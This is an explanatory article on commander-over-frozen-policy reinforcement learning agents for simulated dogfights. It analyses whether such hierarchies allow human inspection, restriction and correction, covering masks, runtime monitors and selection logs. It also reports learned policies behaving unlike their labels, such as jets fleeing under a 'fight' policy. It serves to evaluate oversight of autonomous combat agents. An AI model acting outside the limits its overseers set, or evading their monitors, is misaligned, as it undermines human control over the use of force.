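# Commander policies over frozen low-level policies in learned air combat: what human oversight they allow and what they cannot guarantee

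## The architecture and the claim that it allows human oversight

Some researchers use machine learning to build software pilots for air combat in two levels. The lower level contains several neural networks, called low-level policies. Each can fly an aircraft and fire its weapons, and each is trained for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking or escaping. The upper level is another network, the commander, which repeatedly chooses which low-level policy flies each aircraft during a fight. The designers train the low-level policies first and then freeze them, so that their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the commander learns. Lockheed Martin entered an agent of this type in a US government competition in 2020, and a Swiss group has extended the idea to teams of aircraft since 2023. The published results for these agents come from simulation. The Swiss group argues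 that the two levels make the software's behaviour easier to explain, and it connects its approach with human oversight.

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) simulates dogfights between small teams of F-16 and A-4 jets armed only with cannon. A commander selects the low-level policy that flies each jet by outputting 0 for defend, 1 for engage or 2 for attack. Its inputs describe the jet, its two closest opponents and its nearest friend. Suppose an F-16 is flying under the defend policy with an opponent behind it. The distance between them grows, and the opponent turns away to chase another aircraft. At its next decision, the commander changes its output from 0 to 2, and the attack policy takes control of the F-16. This switch between low-level policies is called a handoff.

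When that number changes, a person watching the screen learns which network has the controls. They can also look up what its designers rewarded in training. The attack policy was rewarded for destroying the enemy, and the reward was larger the more nearly the shot came from behind. This gives the viewer a rough idea of what the aircraft will do in the next few moments, but they can't tell from the number which input decided the choice. The label describes a training objective and does not limit what the aircraft does, so a viewer who treats it as a forecast will sometimes be wrong. The defend policy can also fire, although its designers gave it a small penalty for each shot and no reward for a kill. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), which uses a simpler, two-dimensional version of the system, reports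 that in replays of some fights, aircraft under the fight policy sometimes fled.

### Policies, rewards and options

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. In the standard account, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out before extending it, an agent perceives the state of its environment at each time step and chooses an action. One step later the environment returns a number, the reward, together with a new state. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each available action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward from every state s:

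V^π(s) = E[ r₍t+1₎ + γ r₍t+2₎ + γ² r₍t+3₎ + … | s₍t₎ = s, π ]

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In the air-combat agents, the policy is a neural network that takes inputs such as speed, distance and the angles between two aircraft. The agent may observe less than the full state. Designers shape the network through the reward, so a policy "trained to attack" is, strictly, a policy trained to collect the reward they defined for attacking.

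A single policy, or monolithic policy, is one network that does the whole job, from tactics down to the throttle. It is the natural baseline for a commander. The alternative rests on what Sutton and colleagues call an option, a course of action that lasts for more than one step. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start, the policy π picks the actions while it runs, and the termination condition β gives the probability that it stops in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option may start only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. An option can also time out, but only if its termination condition depends on how long it has been running as well as on the current state.

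A policy over options, μ, chooses among options as an ordinary policy chooses among actions. It selects an option available in the current state, the option runs until it terminates, and μ selects again. The commander is such a policy. In the October 2025 system of Selmonaj and colleagues, an option ends when an aircraft is destroyed or after at most fifteen low-level steps. Their formal definition includes an initiation set, but the commander picks from the same three options each time, and the paper names no states in which any of them is unavailable.

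Sutton and colleagues also point out that any policy over options determines an ordinary policy over actions, which they call the flat policy. The flat policy is a single rule that maps a history to an action, since its next action depends on the option in progress as well as on the current state. In principle, then, a single network with some memory could fly the aircraft the same way as a commander with three options. Any advantage the hierarchy gives a human supervisor (a person who reviews, limits, changes or overrides the system) must come from its internal structure, which lets the supervisor read or block the commander's choice of option, or replace one of the policies.

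The 1999 paper gives some support to the claim that the architecture allows human oversight. Earlier theory treated extended actions as indivisible units, whereas the paper describes options as policies "which can be examined, changed, learned, and planned in their own right". This means that a researcher can analyse an option in terms of its individual actions, not that a person can read a neural network. Each low-level policy in Lockheed Martin's agent has a hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, and dividing a pilot into three such networks does not make any of them easier to read.

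### Why the low-level policies are frozen

Many hierarchical systems keep training both levels. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, contrast their agent with two of them, HIRO and Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies. When both levels learn, the upper level has to cope with non-stationarity. A command that once produced a tight turn may later produce a wide one, which makes experience gathered with the old behaviour misleading. Pope and colleagues avoided this by training each low-level policy towards a target behaviour, freezing its weights, and only then training the network that chooses between the policies. They also say that this lets them reuse agents as modules. In HIRO the lower level carries out sub-tasks, whereas each of Lockheed Martin's low-level policies could fight the whole engagement alone, and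 the upper network chose the one that suited the moment.

Low-level policies are frozen for reasons to do with training, but freezing also affects oversight. If the policies kept learning, a test of "attack" might no longer apply by the time someone relied on the result. A frozen policy remains the same function after testing, so evidence about it can accumulate, and a log entry that names it continues to refer to the same function. However, freezing a policy does not fix the situations in which it has to act. The commander determines many of them, and it was trained after the low-level policies were frozen.

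### From PHANG-MAN to the commander policy

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), eight finalists flew simulated F-16s one against one. Lockheed Martin entered PHANG-MAN, short for Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers. Its upper network, called a policy selector, chose ten times per simulated second among three low-level policies: one that sought a protected position behind the opponent, an aggressive shooter and a conservative shooter. PHANG-MAN came second overall and won all five of its simulated fights against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course.

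Pope and colleagues write a good deal about trust, but they mean trust that comes from showing that the software is effective in a demanding simulator. They argue for the hierarchy on engineering grounds. It decouples the rewards of the two levels and lets a team add a low-level policy where the agent lacks a skill.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) introduced the word "commander" to this line of work. The group works at IDSIA, an artificial-intelligence institute in Lugano, and at armasuisse Science + Technology, which does research for the Swiss defence ministry. Their simulation was two-dimensional and had two aircraft types, each with a fight policy and an escape policy. One commander served every aircraft on the team, choosing whether to fight or escape and, if fighting, which target to engage. The group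 was motivated by military organisation, where individual units make quick decisions, such as whether to fire, and higher levels plan with information from everyone. The paper makes no claim about explanation or oversight.

Two papers followed in 2025. The May paper extends the 2023 study and stays in two dimensions. The October paper moves to three dimensions and a realistic flight model, with defend, engage and attack policies for each of two aircraft types and a separate commander for each type. In both, as in PHANG-MAN, the commander learns to choose among policies that no longer change. These two papers introduced the language of explanation and oversight, some years after the architecture had succeeded in competition.

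### What the designers claim

In their May 2025 paper, Selmonaj and colleagues list explainability among their four contributions. They say that deep learning systems often behave as black boxes and so pose risks in scientific evaluation, and that their approach responds by "enabling explainability through the analysis of its hierarchical components". The paper is about using simulated combat to explore possible courses of action cheaply and without danger, so the explanations are for an analyst studying finished runs. A supervisor deciding whether to intervene during a fight needs something faster, which the paper does not claim to provide.

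The wording in the October paper is stronger. Selmonaj and colleagues write in the introduction that the hierarchy supports "structured and explainable reasoning", and in the last sentence that the approach "aims to ensure human oversight", along with trust and responsible deployment in safety-critical domains. This aim appears in the conclusion after a list of plans for future work, and the paper does not test it. The reported results are wins, draws, losses and how often the commander chose each option. Nobody in the experiments supervises the system, whether by predicting the next manoeuvre from the commander's output, vetoing a choice or repairing a fault. Selmonaj and colleagues plan to connect human pilots with the simulated aircraft and collect their feedback, which might eventually provide such a test.

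An undated web page about the research from SUPSI, the university of applied sciences to which IDSIA partly belongs, also mentions human oversight, but attributes this benefit to testing complex behaviour in simulation before anyone is exposed to danger. That argument is sound within its limits, but it would apply equally to a single policy.

The wider field has not settled the question either. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, cite PHANG-MAN as evidence that a hierarchy can yield "competitive and interpretable behaviour". The competition results support "competitive", but Pierron and Lahire offer no measurement of interpretability. They most likely call the behaviour interpretable because the low-level policies have names a pilot would recognise. They also note that current research concentrates on fully autonomous operations and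 that the gap between simulation and usable systems has not been closed.

The vocabulary can mislead. The May paper's statement that "decision authority is delegated to the higher-level commander" describes one neural network activating others. A commander in an armed force is a person whom others can question and hold responsible. The commander in these systems is a learned function that takes some numbers about nearby aircraft and chooses an option, and its weights are as opaque as those of the networks below it. Its place at the top of the diagram does not show whether any human exercises judgement over the use of force.

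### Three abilities and two kinds of evidence

"Human oversight" covers at least three abilities, and a system can give a supervisor one without the others. Inspecting the system means finding out what it is doing or has done, and why, well enough to predict what it will do. Restricting it means ruling out some behaviour before or during a fight. Correcting it means changing behaviour the supervisor has found to be wrong without making the rest worse.

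The commander architecture offers some support for inspection, restriction and correction. People can inspect the selection record, a log of which option the commander chose, for which aircraft and when. To restrict the system, a designer can add a mask, a rule outside the learned networks that forbids certain options or actions. Such a rule is easy to write because there are only three options. A designer could also add a runtime monitor to either level. This is a separate, checked component that takes over when the aircraft is about to break a limit. To correct the system, an engineer can replace a single faulty low-level policy.

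A commander is an advantage for oversight only if it allows more than a single policy does. Engineers can log a single policy's actions, filter its outputs, run a monitor alongside it and retrain it. Explanation does not require a commander either. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) explains a simulated fighter agent's behavior by comparing the rewards for the actions the agent took with those for the alternatives.

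Claims about these abilities can also differ in strength. A guarantee holds in every case that its stated assumptions cover. For example, if a mask removes attack from the commander's options at every decision and nothing bypasses the mask, the attack policy never flies the aircraft, even in untested states. This guarantee covers only which network runs, so the defend policy could still fire.

A success rate describes only the tests that produced it. If a team flies 1,000 independent simulated fights and sees no violation of a rule, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Even that bound applies only to fights drawn in the same way as the tests, and a real opponent has reason to seek out different ones. Small differences in conditions can also change the outcome. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks with identical inputs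 gave outputs differing by around one part in a million when they ran on a different type of graphics processor. Over a fight, with fifty actions per simulated second, the differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team then trained all its policies with truncated inputs and outputs.

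## How the two levels are trained, frozen and compared with a single policy

The October 2025 system has three low-level policies and a commander for each of its two aircraft types, making eight networks to train. Selmonaj and colleagues trained the low-level policies in duels, froze them, and then trained the commanders in simulated three-against-three fights. The commanders could therefore use only the skills learned in duels.

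### The rewards behind the three names

A low-level policy observes its own aircraft and the nearest enemy. It sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, and decides when to fire the cannon. The simulated cannon covers a zone 3.5 kilometres long and eight degrees wide, and each simulation step of fire has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a target inside it. Two steps destroy the target 96 per cent of the time, so the outcome of a duel depends mostly on which jet gets into position first.

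The engage policy learns to reach that position. Its reward depends on two angles, α and τ, which are both zero when the jet is directly behind its opponent and pointing straight at it. It also depends on the roll angle ρ and the distance d. Each quantity gives a factor between 0 and 1:

A = exp(−(α/10°)²), T = exp(−(τ/10°)⁴), R = exp(−(ρ/25°)²)

D = 1 up to 3.5 km, and exp(−((d − 3.5 km)/10 km)²) beyond that

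The reward at each step is then

engage = 0.05·√(A·T·R·D) − 0.1·s − 5·c

where s is 1 if the jet fires, and c is 1 if it crashes, leaves the map or falls to enemy fire. Otherwise both are 0. The positioning term fades quickly. A jet that is level, in range and 5° off in both angles gets 0.043 per step, close to the maximum of 0.05, but at 15° off it gets about 0.001. An untrained policy flying more or less at random would almost never be so well placed, which is a good reason to start with easy opponents.

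The attack policy gets a looser positioning reward, without the factor T, and a bonus k for a kill:

attack = 0.05·√(A·R·D) + k − 0.1·s − 5·c

On the step of a kill, k = 4.5·cos τ + 5.5, which ranges from 1 to 10. Selmonaj and colleagues intended it to be highest for a kill from behind. These numbers favour shooting less strongly than the name suggests. With the group's discount factor of 0.995, holding a perfect position for ever at 0.05 per step is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.995) = 10, the same as the best possible kill. A flawless pursuer with unlimited time would therefore gain nothing by firing. Real pursuit is never flawless, so a kill should normally be worth more, but how aggressive the policy becomes depends on the balance of these coefficients.

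For the defend policy, the reward is

defend = (d′ − d)/m − 0.1·s − 5·c

where d′ is the distance to the enemy one step later and m is the size of the map. Leaving discounting aside, the distance terms over a whole fight add up to the final distance minus the starting distance, divided by m. They cannot come to much more than 1 however long the fight lasts, while the loss of the aircraft costs 5.

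Selmonaj and colleagues had already run into problems with a distance reward in their May 2025 system. They trained that system's escape policy with penalties alone: 2 points for getting shot down or hitting a friend, and 5 for leaving the map. They also tried adding 0.1 for every step spent more than 13 kilometres from the enemy and subtracting 0.1 for every step within 6 kilometres, but aircraft trained this way survived for slightly less time. A version that also rewarded speed did worst, because the faster aircraft flew off the map more often. The paper's explanation is that an aircraft could collect enough distance reward to end with a positive total even after the enemy had shot it down. The October formula avoids this by rewarding only changes in distance.

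### Four levels of opponent

The low-level policies train one against one, because the designers thought that observing more aircraft might add noise and make precise control harder to learn. A policy keeps its weights as it moves from one level to the next, and the opponents improve:

- Level 1: the opponent flies towards random preset points.
- Level 2: the opponent flies at the learner, with slight disturbances, and fires by a hand-written rule.
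- Level 3: the policy fights a copy of itself, which is known as self-play.
- Level 4: in each fight the opponent runs an engage, attack or defend policy from level 3, chosen at random. This is league play, and it prepares the policy for more than one style of opponent.

The last level of training, level 4, improved the attack policies. Selmonaj and colleagues matched each level-4 policy against its own level-3 version. The level-4 policy for the F-16 won 64 per cent of its duels and lost 15 per cent, and the one for the A-4 won 56 per cent and lost 19 per cent. The rest were draws.

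Each low-level policy took about 10 hours on a 32-core processor for the first training level and up to 30 hours for each later one. Six policies with four training levels each could therefore take as much as 600 hours, compared with 60 for the two commanders. Most of the training is finished before the commanders' training begins.

### Training the commander

The commanders face opponents that have no commander. Each opponent flies one of the level-4 policies, with a probability of 40 per cent for attack, 40 per cent for engage and 20 per cent for defend. During training, a second network, the critic, receives the full state of the fight and estimates how promising each situation is. The commander receives information about only a few nearby aircraft, so each jet can run it separately after training.

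The commander's reward has two terms, one that adds 2·cos τ + 3 for a kill, which lies between 1 and 5, and one that subtracts 5 for the loss of an aircraft. The best possible kill therefore cancels out one loss. The software sums these terms over the steps for which an option runs. Neither term depends on which options the commander chose or how often it switched between them, so training did not penalize rapid switching or reward choices that a person would find natural.

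The May system did give some credit of that kind. Selmonaj and colleagues gave the commander a bonus of 0.1 when it ordered a jet to attack an opponent less than 5 kilometres away and within 15° of the jet's nose. The commander received the same bonus for ordering an escape when the opponent had that advantage and the jet was facing away. The best version of the system won 63.7 per cent of its 3-vs-3 fights with the bonus and 55.9 per cent without it. The bonus had mixed effects in versions where one commander network controlled the whole team at once. It at least pushes the commander towards a rule that a supervisor can write down, whereas the October commander had to learn its own rule.

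The two systems also differ in when the commander chooses. The October commander's limit of fifteen low-level steps equals 0.15 simulated seconds, if each low-level step takes one step of the 100-hertz simulation. In the formal model, when one aircraft's current option ends, all the others' end too, so the loss of one aircraft leads to a new choice for all the rest. The May commander chose again after ten steps, typically about one simulated second, or sooner after an important event, such as an aircraft coming within 5 kilometres of the map's edge or either side gaining a good firing position.

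In PHANG-MAN, the 2020 agent, each choice by the selector always lasted five low-level actions. Pope and colleagues trained the low-level policies for up to a month and the selector for up to a week. The agents trained against thirty different opponents and copies of themselves, and an agent faced the harder opponents only once it was winning more than it lost. The two shooter policies started their training fights with one aircraft in the other's sights. The policy that sought a protected position behind the opponent started from a much wider range of conditions.

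PHANG-MAN's aggressive and conservative shooters were trained with only slightly different rewards, built from the same four terms. The weight on hitting the opponent was 3 at every distance for the conservative shooter. For the aggressive one, it rose from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, and the penalty for being in the opponent's sights changed with distance in a similar way. With these weights, the conservative shooter learned to hold a scoring position, while the aggressive one learned to take more damaging shots at greater risk. The selector's reward closely followed the competition's damage score, with smaller terms for pointing at the opponent and staying above the minimum altitude.

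### What freezing fixes and what it leaves open

Freezing a policy keeps its mapping from input to output fixed. Engineers can do this with a single policy. None of the agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials could learn during the events, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an account of the final. With a two-level design, engineers can also freeze the low-level policy while they train, retrain or replace the commander.

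Even with a fixed mapping, two fights with identical starts may develop differently, because these policies output probabilities and the software can draw an action from them at random. A designer can prevent this by always taking the most probable action. PHANG-MAN's selector did something similar by activating the low-level policy with the highest of three output values. Memory is another source of variation. The commander in the May system contains a recurrent unit, which carries information from one decision to the next, so its choice depends on the earlier course of the fight as well as on what it observes now, and an engineer needs both to reproduce that choice.

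Freezing a policy also doesn't control which inputs it receives. The October policies were trained in duels, but the commander then used them in fights with six aircraft, where they still observed only the nearest enemy. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that fixed low-level controllers may limit how well the system adapts to fast-changing or new situations. An opponent can exploit this. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a human pilot who had lost four simulated fights to the winning agent flew down towards the minimum altitude in the fifth. Aviation Week reports that in earlier events the developer's agents had broken that limit in almost half of their defensive situations. The developers had since worked on the problem, and the agent won again, but the pilot could look for a weakness between fights while the agent could not learn from them.

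The last source of variation is the computer hardware, which could change who won in PHANG-MAN's case. Pope and colleagues suspect that different types of graphics processor round numbers differently, but they did not confirm it. A discrepancy of about 10⁻⁶ has no visible effect on one movement of the controls, but it very slightly changes the aircraft's next position and therefore the agent's next input. Over a fight, the aircraft drifts away from its original path.

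The remedy was to truncate state values to six decimal places and action values to two. Suppose one processor computes a stick position of 0.437281 and the other 0.437282. Truncation makes both 0.43, so the difference never reaches the aircraft. Truncation also applied during training, so the policies learned with the same coarse controls they would later use. It did not obviously harm performance. Over 300 evaluation fights, wins minus losses were 111 for the last agent without truncation, 98 for one with truncation in the selector only, and 116 and 134 for two with truncation at both levels. Chance alone could shift such a total by about 15.

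Truncation cannot fully remove the problem. If one processor computes 0.4299997 and the other 0.4300003, the results are 0.42 and 0.43, so truncation has enlarged the difference. If outputs are spread evenly, a discrepancy of 10⁻⁶ will fall across a boundary about once in 10,000 values. PHANG-MAN set four controls fifty times a second, and a fight could last 300 seconds, which makes 60,000 values and about six mismatches in the longest fights. Many fights were shorter, and controls held at their limits would produce fewer mismatches. Pope and colleagues do not report how often outcomes still differed between processors after the change. A test result for a frozen policy, whether single or part of a hierarchy, therefore applies to a particular combination of weights, software and hardware, and anyone who relies on it should repeat at least part of the test on the computer that will fly the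 aircraft. A hierarchy adds another place where a small error can grow, because when two options are nearly tied, a difference of a millionth can decide which network takes control.

### The comparison with a single policy

If the two levels also perform better than a single policy, a designer does not have to trade performance for easier supervision. Selmonaj and colleagues compared their October system with a single policy that flew each jet directly and received the full state of the fight, which is more than a commander observes. They ran 1,000 simulated fights for each team size, against opponents that were more aggressive than in training and chose to attack 70 per cent of the time.

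| Fight | Hierarchy: win / draw / loss | Single policy: win / draw / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3-vs-3 | 90% / 3% / 7% | 0% / 2% / 98% |
| 5-vs-5 | 87% / 4% / 9% | 0% / 5% / 95% |
| 10-vs-10 | 83% / 6% / 11% | 0% / 6% / 94% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the architecture may not be the cause, since an equivalent flat policy exists in principle. The single policy's score of zero suggests that it never learned to fight competently, and an obvious possible reason is how it was trained. The hierarchical agents used low-level policies trained against four successive levels of opponent, including self-play and league play, while the single policy faced the strong mixed opponents from the start. The paper does not report the single policy's reward or training time.

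The paper acknowledges the decision to "omit an explicit ablation study of the components", meaning a test that removes the staged opponents or the league play while leaving everything else unchanged. According to the paper, the comparison with the single policy already reflects the absence of those components. That is accurate, but the comparison removes the hierarchy, the staged opponents and the league play all at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

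The comparison in the May 2025 paper has the same weakness and a further one. Selmonaj and colleagues trained their single policy directly against the scripted opponents of level 3, again without the curriculum. In the same paper, they had trained the fight policy with and without its curriculum, and it did better with the curriculum, so they had already found that one of the things the baseline lacked helps by itself.

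The baseline's reward is a further weakness. It merged the fighting and fleeing objectives so that one network would learn both, and it gave 0.1 for every step spent more than 13 kilometres from the enemy. This is the positive half of the distance reward that had made the escape policy worse. At the discount rate of 0.95 used throughout, staying away for ever yields a total of 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, which was also the maximum reward for a kill. The single policy could therefore do as well by keeping its distance as by winning quickly. The hierarchical system never faced this conflict, because its fight and escape policies had separate rewards. Separating them may be a real advantage of the design, but a better-balanced merged reward would have tested it more fairly.

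Choosing the right moment for each policy seems to matter a great deal, and the same experiments give better evidence for this narrower claim. The opponents in the October evaluation flew the same frozen low-level policies as the hierarchical team and used attack about as often, 70 per cent of the time against the commander's 76 per cent in the 3-vs-3 fights. The main difference was that a trained commander chose the policies for one side and a random draw chose them for the other. The commander's side won 90 per cent of the fights and lost 7 per cent. In the May system, where both sides also had equal ammunition, it won 63.7 per cent and lost 16.2 per cent. If an opponent keeps the policy it was given at the start, part of the commander's advantage may come simply from being able to change policy during a fight.

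Pope and colleagues also compared PHANG-MAN with its own low-level policies. They report that, against every individual opponent, the hierarchical agent won at least as often as its best low-level policy did alone, and often much more. In 100 direct fights against each, the competition version beat the conservative shooter 62 to 26 and the aggressive shooter 65 to 16. An earlier version, which combined the conservative shooter with one other policy, beat that shooter by only 46 to 45.

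These results probably make the hierarchy look somewhat better than it is. The selector had trained against individual low-level policies, the kind of opponent it met in the test, and the team picked the competition version from thirteen candidates partly for its results in these fights. The shooters were specialists trained from starts with one aircraft already in the other's sights, but the test included neutral starts. From those starts, they were easier to beat than a single policy trained for the whole fight would have been.

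A matched comparison would give a single network the same levels of opponent, the same league, a comparable amount of training and a reward tuned with equal care, then test it and the hierarchy against the same opponents. Including a version of the hierarchy that chooses its options at random would help separate the value of the low-level training from that of the commander.

### Why hierarchy can help

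Work outside air combat gives some idea of what such a comparison might find. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while single-level agents made almost no progress. The paper investigated the cause of this contrast, which resembles the one in the October table.

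Nachum and colleagues considered two broad explanations for the benefits of hierarchy. A hierarchy might make learning easier, because the upper level makes fewer and more meaningful decisions. Or it might improve exploration, because an agent that commits to a direction for several steps reaches places that random joint movements never would. To separate the two, they trained a single-level agent on experience that a hierarchical agent had collected, so it had the benefit of the exploration without the structure. On three of the four tasks, it performed about as well as the hierarchy, provided that it learned from rewards summed over several steps. They then designed two simpler exploration methods, inspired by hierarchy, that made single-level agents competitive.

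If the same holds in air combat, giving the single policy useful experience to learn from, for example through staged opponents, would close most of the gap in the October table. But the 2019 study trained both levels of its hierarchies on the task, whereas the air-combat designers give each low-level policy its own reward and then freeze it. The robot also had no opponent, and in the maze task the single-level agent did not catch up. Nachum and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the tasks they examined.

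### The agent that beat PHANG-MAN

The AlphaDogfight Trials offer a different kind of evidence, since independent teams competed under the same rules. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the event from the perspective of its organisers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. PHANG-MAN won its semi-final 13–2, counted in kills, and lost the final 16–4 to Falco, an agent from the small company Heron Systems. Falco then beat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, so the results against human pilots do not show which agent was better.

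Falco was probably a single policy. Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, told Host in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that the company used reinforcement learning for everything from controlling the aircraft to tactical decisions, while some rivals had a "hybrid-hierarchical model". Aviation Today (2020) quotes Benjamin Bell, who led Falco's development, referring to "the neural network" that controls the plane. Neither Darcey nor Bell says outright that Falco consisted of one network.

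Falco also had training that the Swiss baselines lacked. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Darcey describes a simple reward based mainly on the angle and distance to the target, a competitive league of agents and the equivalent of 31 years of flying. Aviation Week reports that the league had 102 agents. Falco learned its best-known move, an opening head-on shot, without being programmed to use it. Darcey thinks the move emerged because the agents in the league had become so good at conventional manoeuvres that their fights kept ending in draws. Like Falco, the agent in *TempFuser* (2023) has no commander. Its network turns the recent trajectories of both aircraft directly into flight controls, and its developers report that it outperforms its opponents in simulated dogfights.

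Heron's victory does not show that single policies are better. Bell credited much of it to smooth control at about 10 commands per second, while most rivals, including PHANG-MAN, used about 50. The teams also used different learning algorithms. Heron started with soft actor-critic, which PHANG-MAN used, but its results stopped improving until it switched to proximal policy optimization. The rules suited Falco's style too. Both aircraft had perfect information about each other, and the simulation omitted the safety rules of real training, which forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and restrict head-on shots.

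The final shows that winning under those conditions did not require a two-level design. It also suggests that the zero in the October table more likely reflects a failure of training than a limit on what a single policy can do. Neither team built its agent to be supervised during a fight. Darcey told Overt Defense that Falco could not accept human input, and Pope and colleagues describe no such input for PHANG-MAN.

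## Reading the commander's choices

The selection record in the October 2025 system lists one of three options for each aircraft at every decision, and the simplest way to read it is to count how often each option appears. In 3-vs-3 fights, Selmonaj and colleagues found that the commander chose attack 76 per cent of the time, engage 20 per cent and defend 4 per cent. They treat these totals as showing the team's strategy, and conclude that the commander becomes more cautious as the fights get larger. They also trained a second commander with a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and tested it the same way.

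| Fight | First commander: attack / engage / defend | Wins | Second commander: attack / engage / defend | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-vs-3 | 76% / 20% / 4% | 90% | 56% / 40% / 4% | 88% |
| 5-vs-5 | 77% / 18% / 5% | 87% | 59% / 36% / 5% | 82% |
| 10-vs-10 | 72% / 21% / 7% | 83% | 61% / 33% / 6% | 80% |

The first commander's shift towards caution is small and uneven. Its share of attack rises by one point before falling by five. The second commander attacks more as the fights grow, although it also defends slightly more. In 3-vs-3 fights, it wins almost as often as the first but chooses engage twice as often. The shares therefore describe one trained network and don't show how much aggression the task requires.

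The commander also cannot directly observe the size of the fight, because it sees only a few nearby aircraft. Extra aircraft can affect its output only by changing what happens among those few, for instance by putting an enemy behind the jet more often. A commander that applied the same rule in every fight could therefore choose defend more often in larger ones. The totals can fairly be described as "more cautious", but they do not show that the network learned to be more careful in larger fights.

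How often a commander chooses to fight also does not show how good it is. In their May 2025 paper, Selmonaj and colleagues compared sixteen versions of the commander for their two-dimensional system. The versions chose to fight in 68.4 to 93.7 per cent of their decisions. Two versions chose to fight more than 90 per cent of the time, but one won 59.9 per cent of its fights and the other 47.4 per cent.

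The commander's choices also depend on the opponent. Pope and colleagues plotted how often PHANG-MAN's selector used each low-level policy during training. The usage profile against Randy, an opponent that made random moves, differed greatly from the one against a copy of PHANG-MAN. A selector that adapts to its opponent should produce such differences, but they mean that an analyst can't interpret a usage profile without knowing the opponent. The profiles also mix the effect of the opponent with changes in the selector as it learned.

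The totals also leave out the order of the choices. If the October commander drew each option at random in the proportions 76, 20 and 4, it would switch at 38 per cent of its decisions, or about two and a half times a second if it chooses every 0.15 seconds. A jet that defended only at the start of the fight could produce the same totals. Pope and colleagues show the order for two fights by plotting every selection against the angle between PHANG-MAN's nose and its opponent, so a reader can match changes of policy to events in the fight. In one of them, PHANG-MAN starts with an advantage, closes in, overshoots after about ten seconds, and repeatedly gets the opponent in its sights between about 22 and 26 seconds before winning.

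### How much one choice can tell

Selmonaj and colleagues do not calculate how much information a choice carries, but their published shares set an upper limit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Applying Shannon's entropy formula to the 3-vs-3 shares gives the average for each choice:

H = −(0.76·log₂ 0.76 + 0.20·log₂ 0.20 + 0.04·log₂ 0.04) ≈ 0.95 bits

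Three equally common options would give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, per choice. The commander's choices carry at most 0.95 bits on average because they are easier to guess. Someone who always guessed "attack" would be right three times out of four. A viewer who can see the aircraft or remembers the previous choice can guess even better, and so learns less from each new entry.

By the same calculation, an entry of "attack" carries 0.4 bits of information, "engage" 2.3 and "defend" 4.6. A supervisor with little time should therefore first review the moments when the commander chose to defend.

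The low-level policy sets four continuous controls at every step and decides whether to fire. An option of fifteen steps therefore produces 75 outputs, but the record has a single entry for them, which carries less than one bit on average. This record is much easier to follow than a log of every stick movement would be, and one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the jet is about to fire, if the choice of option corresponds to the answer. But the entry does not show which of many possible manoeuvres the policy flies.

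At one choice per jet every 0.15 seconds, three jets produce twenty entries a second and ten jets produce about 67. Nobody could read these one by one during a fight. A display could show the option each jet ran for most of the last second, but this would hide brief switches.

The May system produces fewer entries, but each can carry more information because a choice to fight also specifies which of two opponents to target. The best version chose to fight 87.1 per cent of the time, so the choice between fighting and escaping carries 0.55 bits. The target can add up to one bit whenever the commander chooses to fight, which makes the maximum about 1.4 bits per entry, with entries typically made once a second. A viewer can also easily check the target by seeing whether the jet turns towards it. When the commander could choose only between fighting and escaping, and the fight policy went for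 the nearest opponent, the win rate was about ten percentage points lower. Choosing the target helped in all eight comparisons of this kind.

### When the name and the behaviour differ

Whether an aircraft behaves as its option's name suggests has to be tested. The most important evidence that it sometimes does not comes from Selmonaj and colleagues' May paper, which reports that aircraft fled under the fight policy, for example when their side far outnumbered the other. They write that this might be a "fail case". The jets should have kept fighting instead of leaving the map, and only the commander should make tactical decisions such as whether to retreat.

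The paper's suggested explanation is that the policies had too little training in lopsided fights. The fight policy had trained in 2-vs-2 fights and observed only one opponent and one friend. Its reward gave no reason to expect this behaviour, because fleeing risked leaving the map, which carried the heaviest penalty.

The paper doesn't say how often this happened, and it may have been rare. The researchers found it by watching replays, which matters for inspection because these moments would look like any others in the selection record, with the commander choosing to fight a named target. Software could find more of them by comparing the record with the aircraft's movements and flagging every stretch in which the fight policy is active while the jet points away from its target and the distance keeps growing. This would raise some false alarms, since a pilot may fly away to turn and attack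 again.

A policy's name can also mislead when the policy does what its designers wanted. PHANG-MAN's conservative shooter is conservative only in how it attacks. In defence it avoids the opponent's sights equally at all distances, which Pope and colleagues say makes it "a relatively aggressive evader". The aggressive shooter avoids close shots more than distant ones, and so evades less aggressively. A supervisor would therefore be wrong to expect gentle flying when the selector picks the conservative shooter with an enemy behind.

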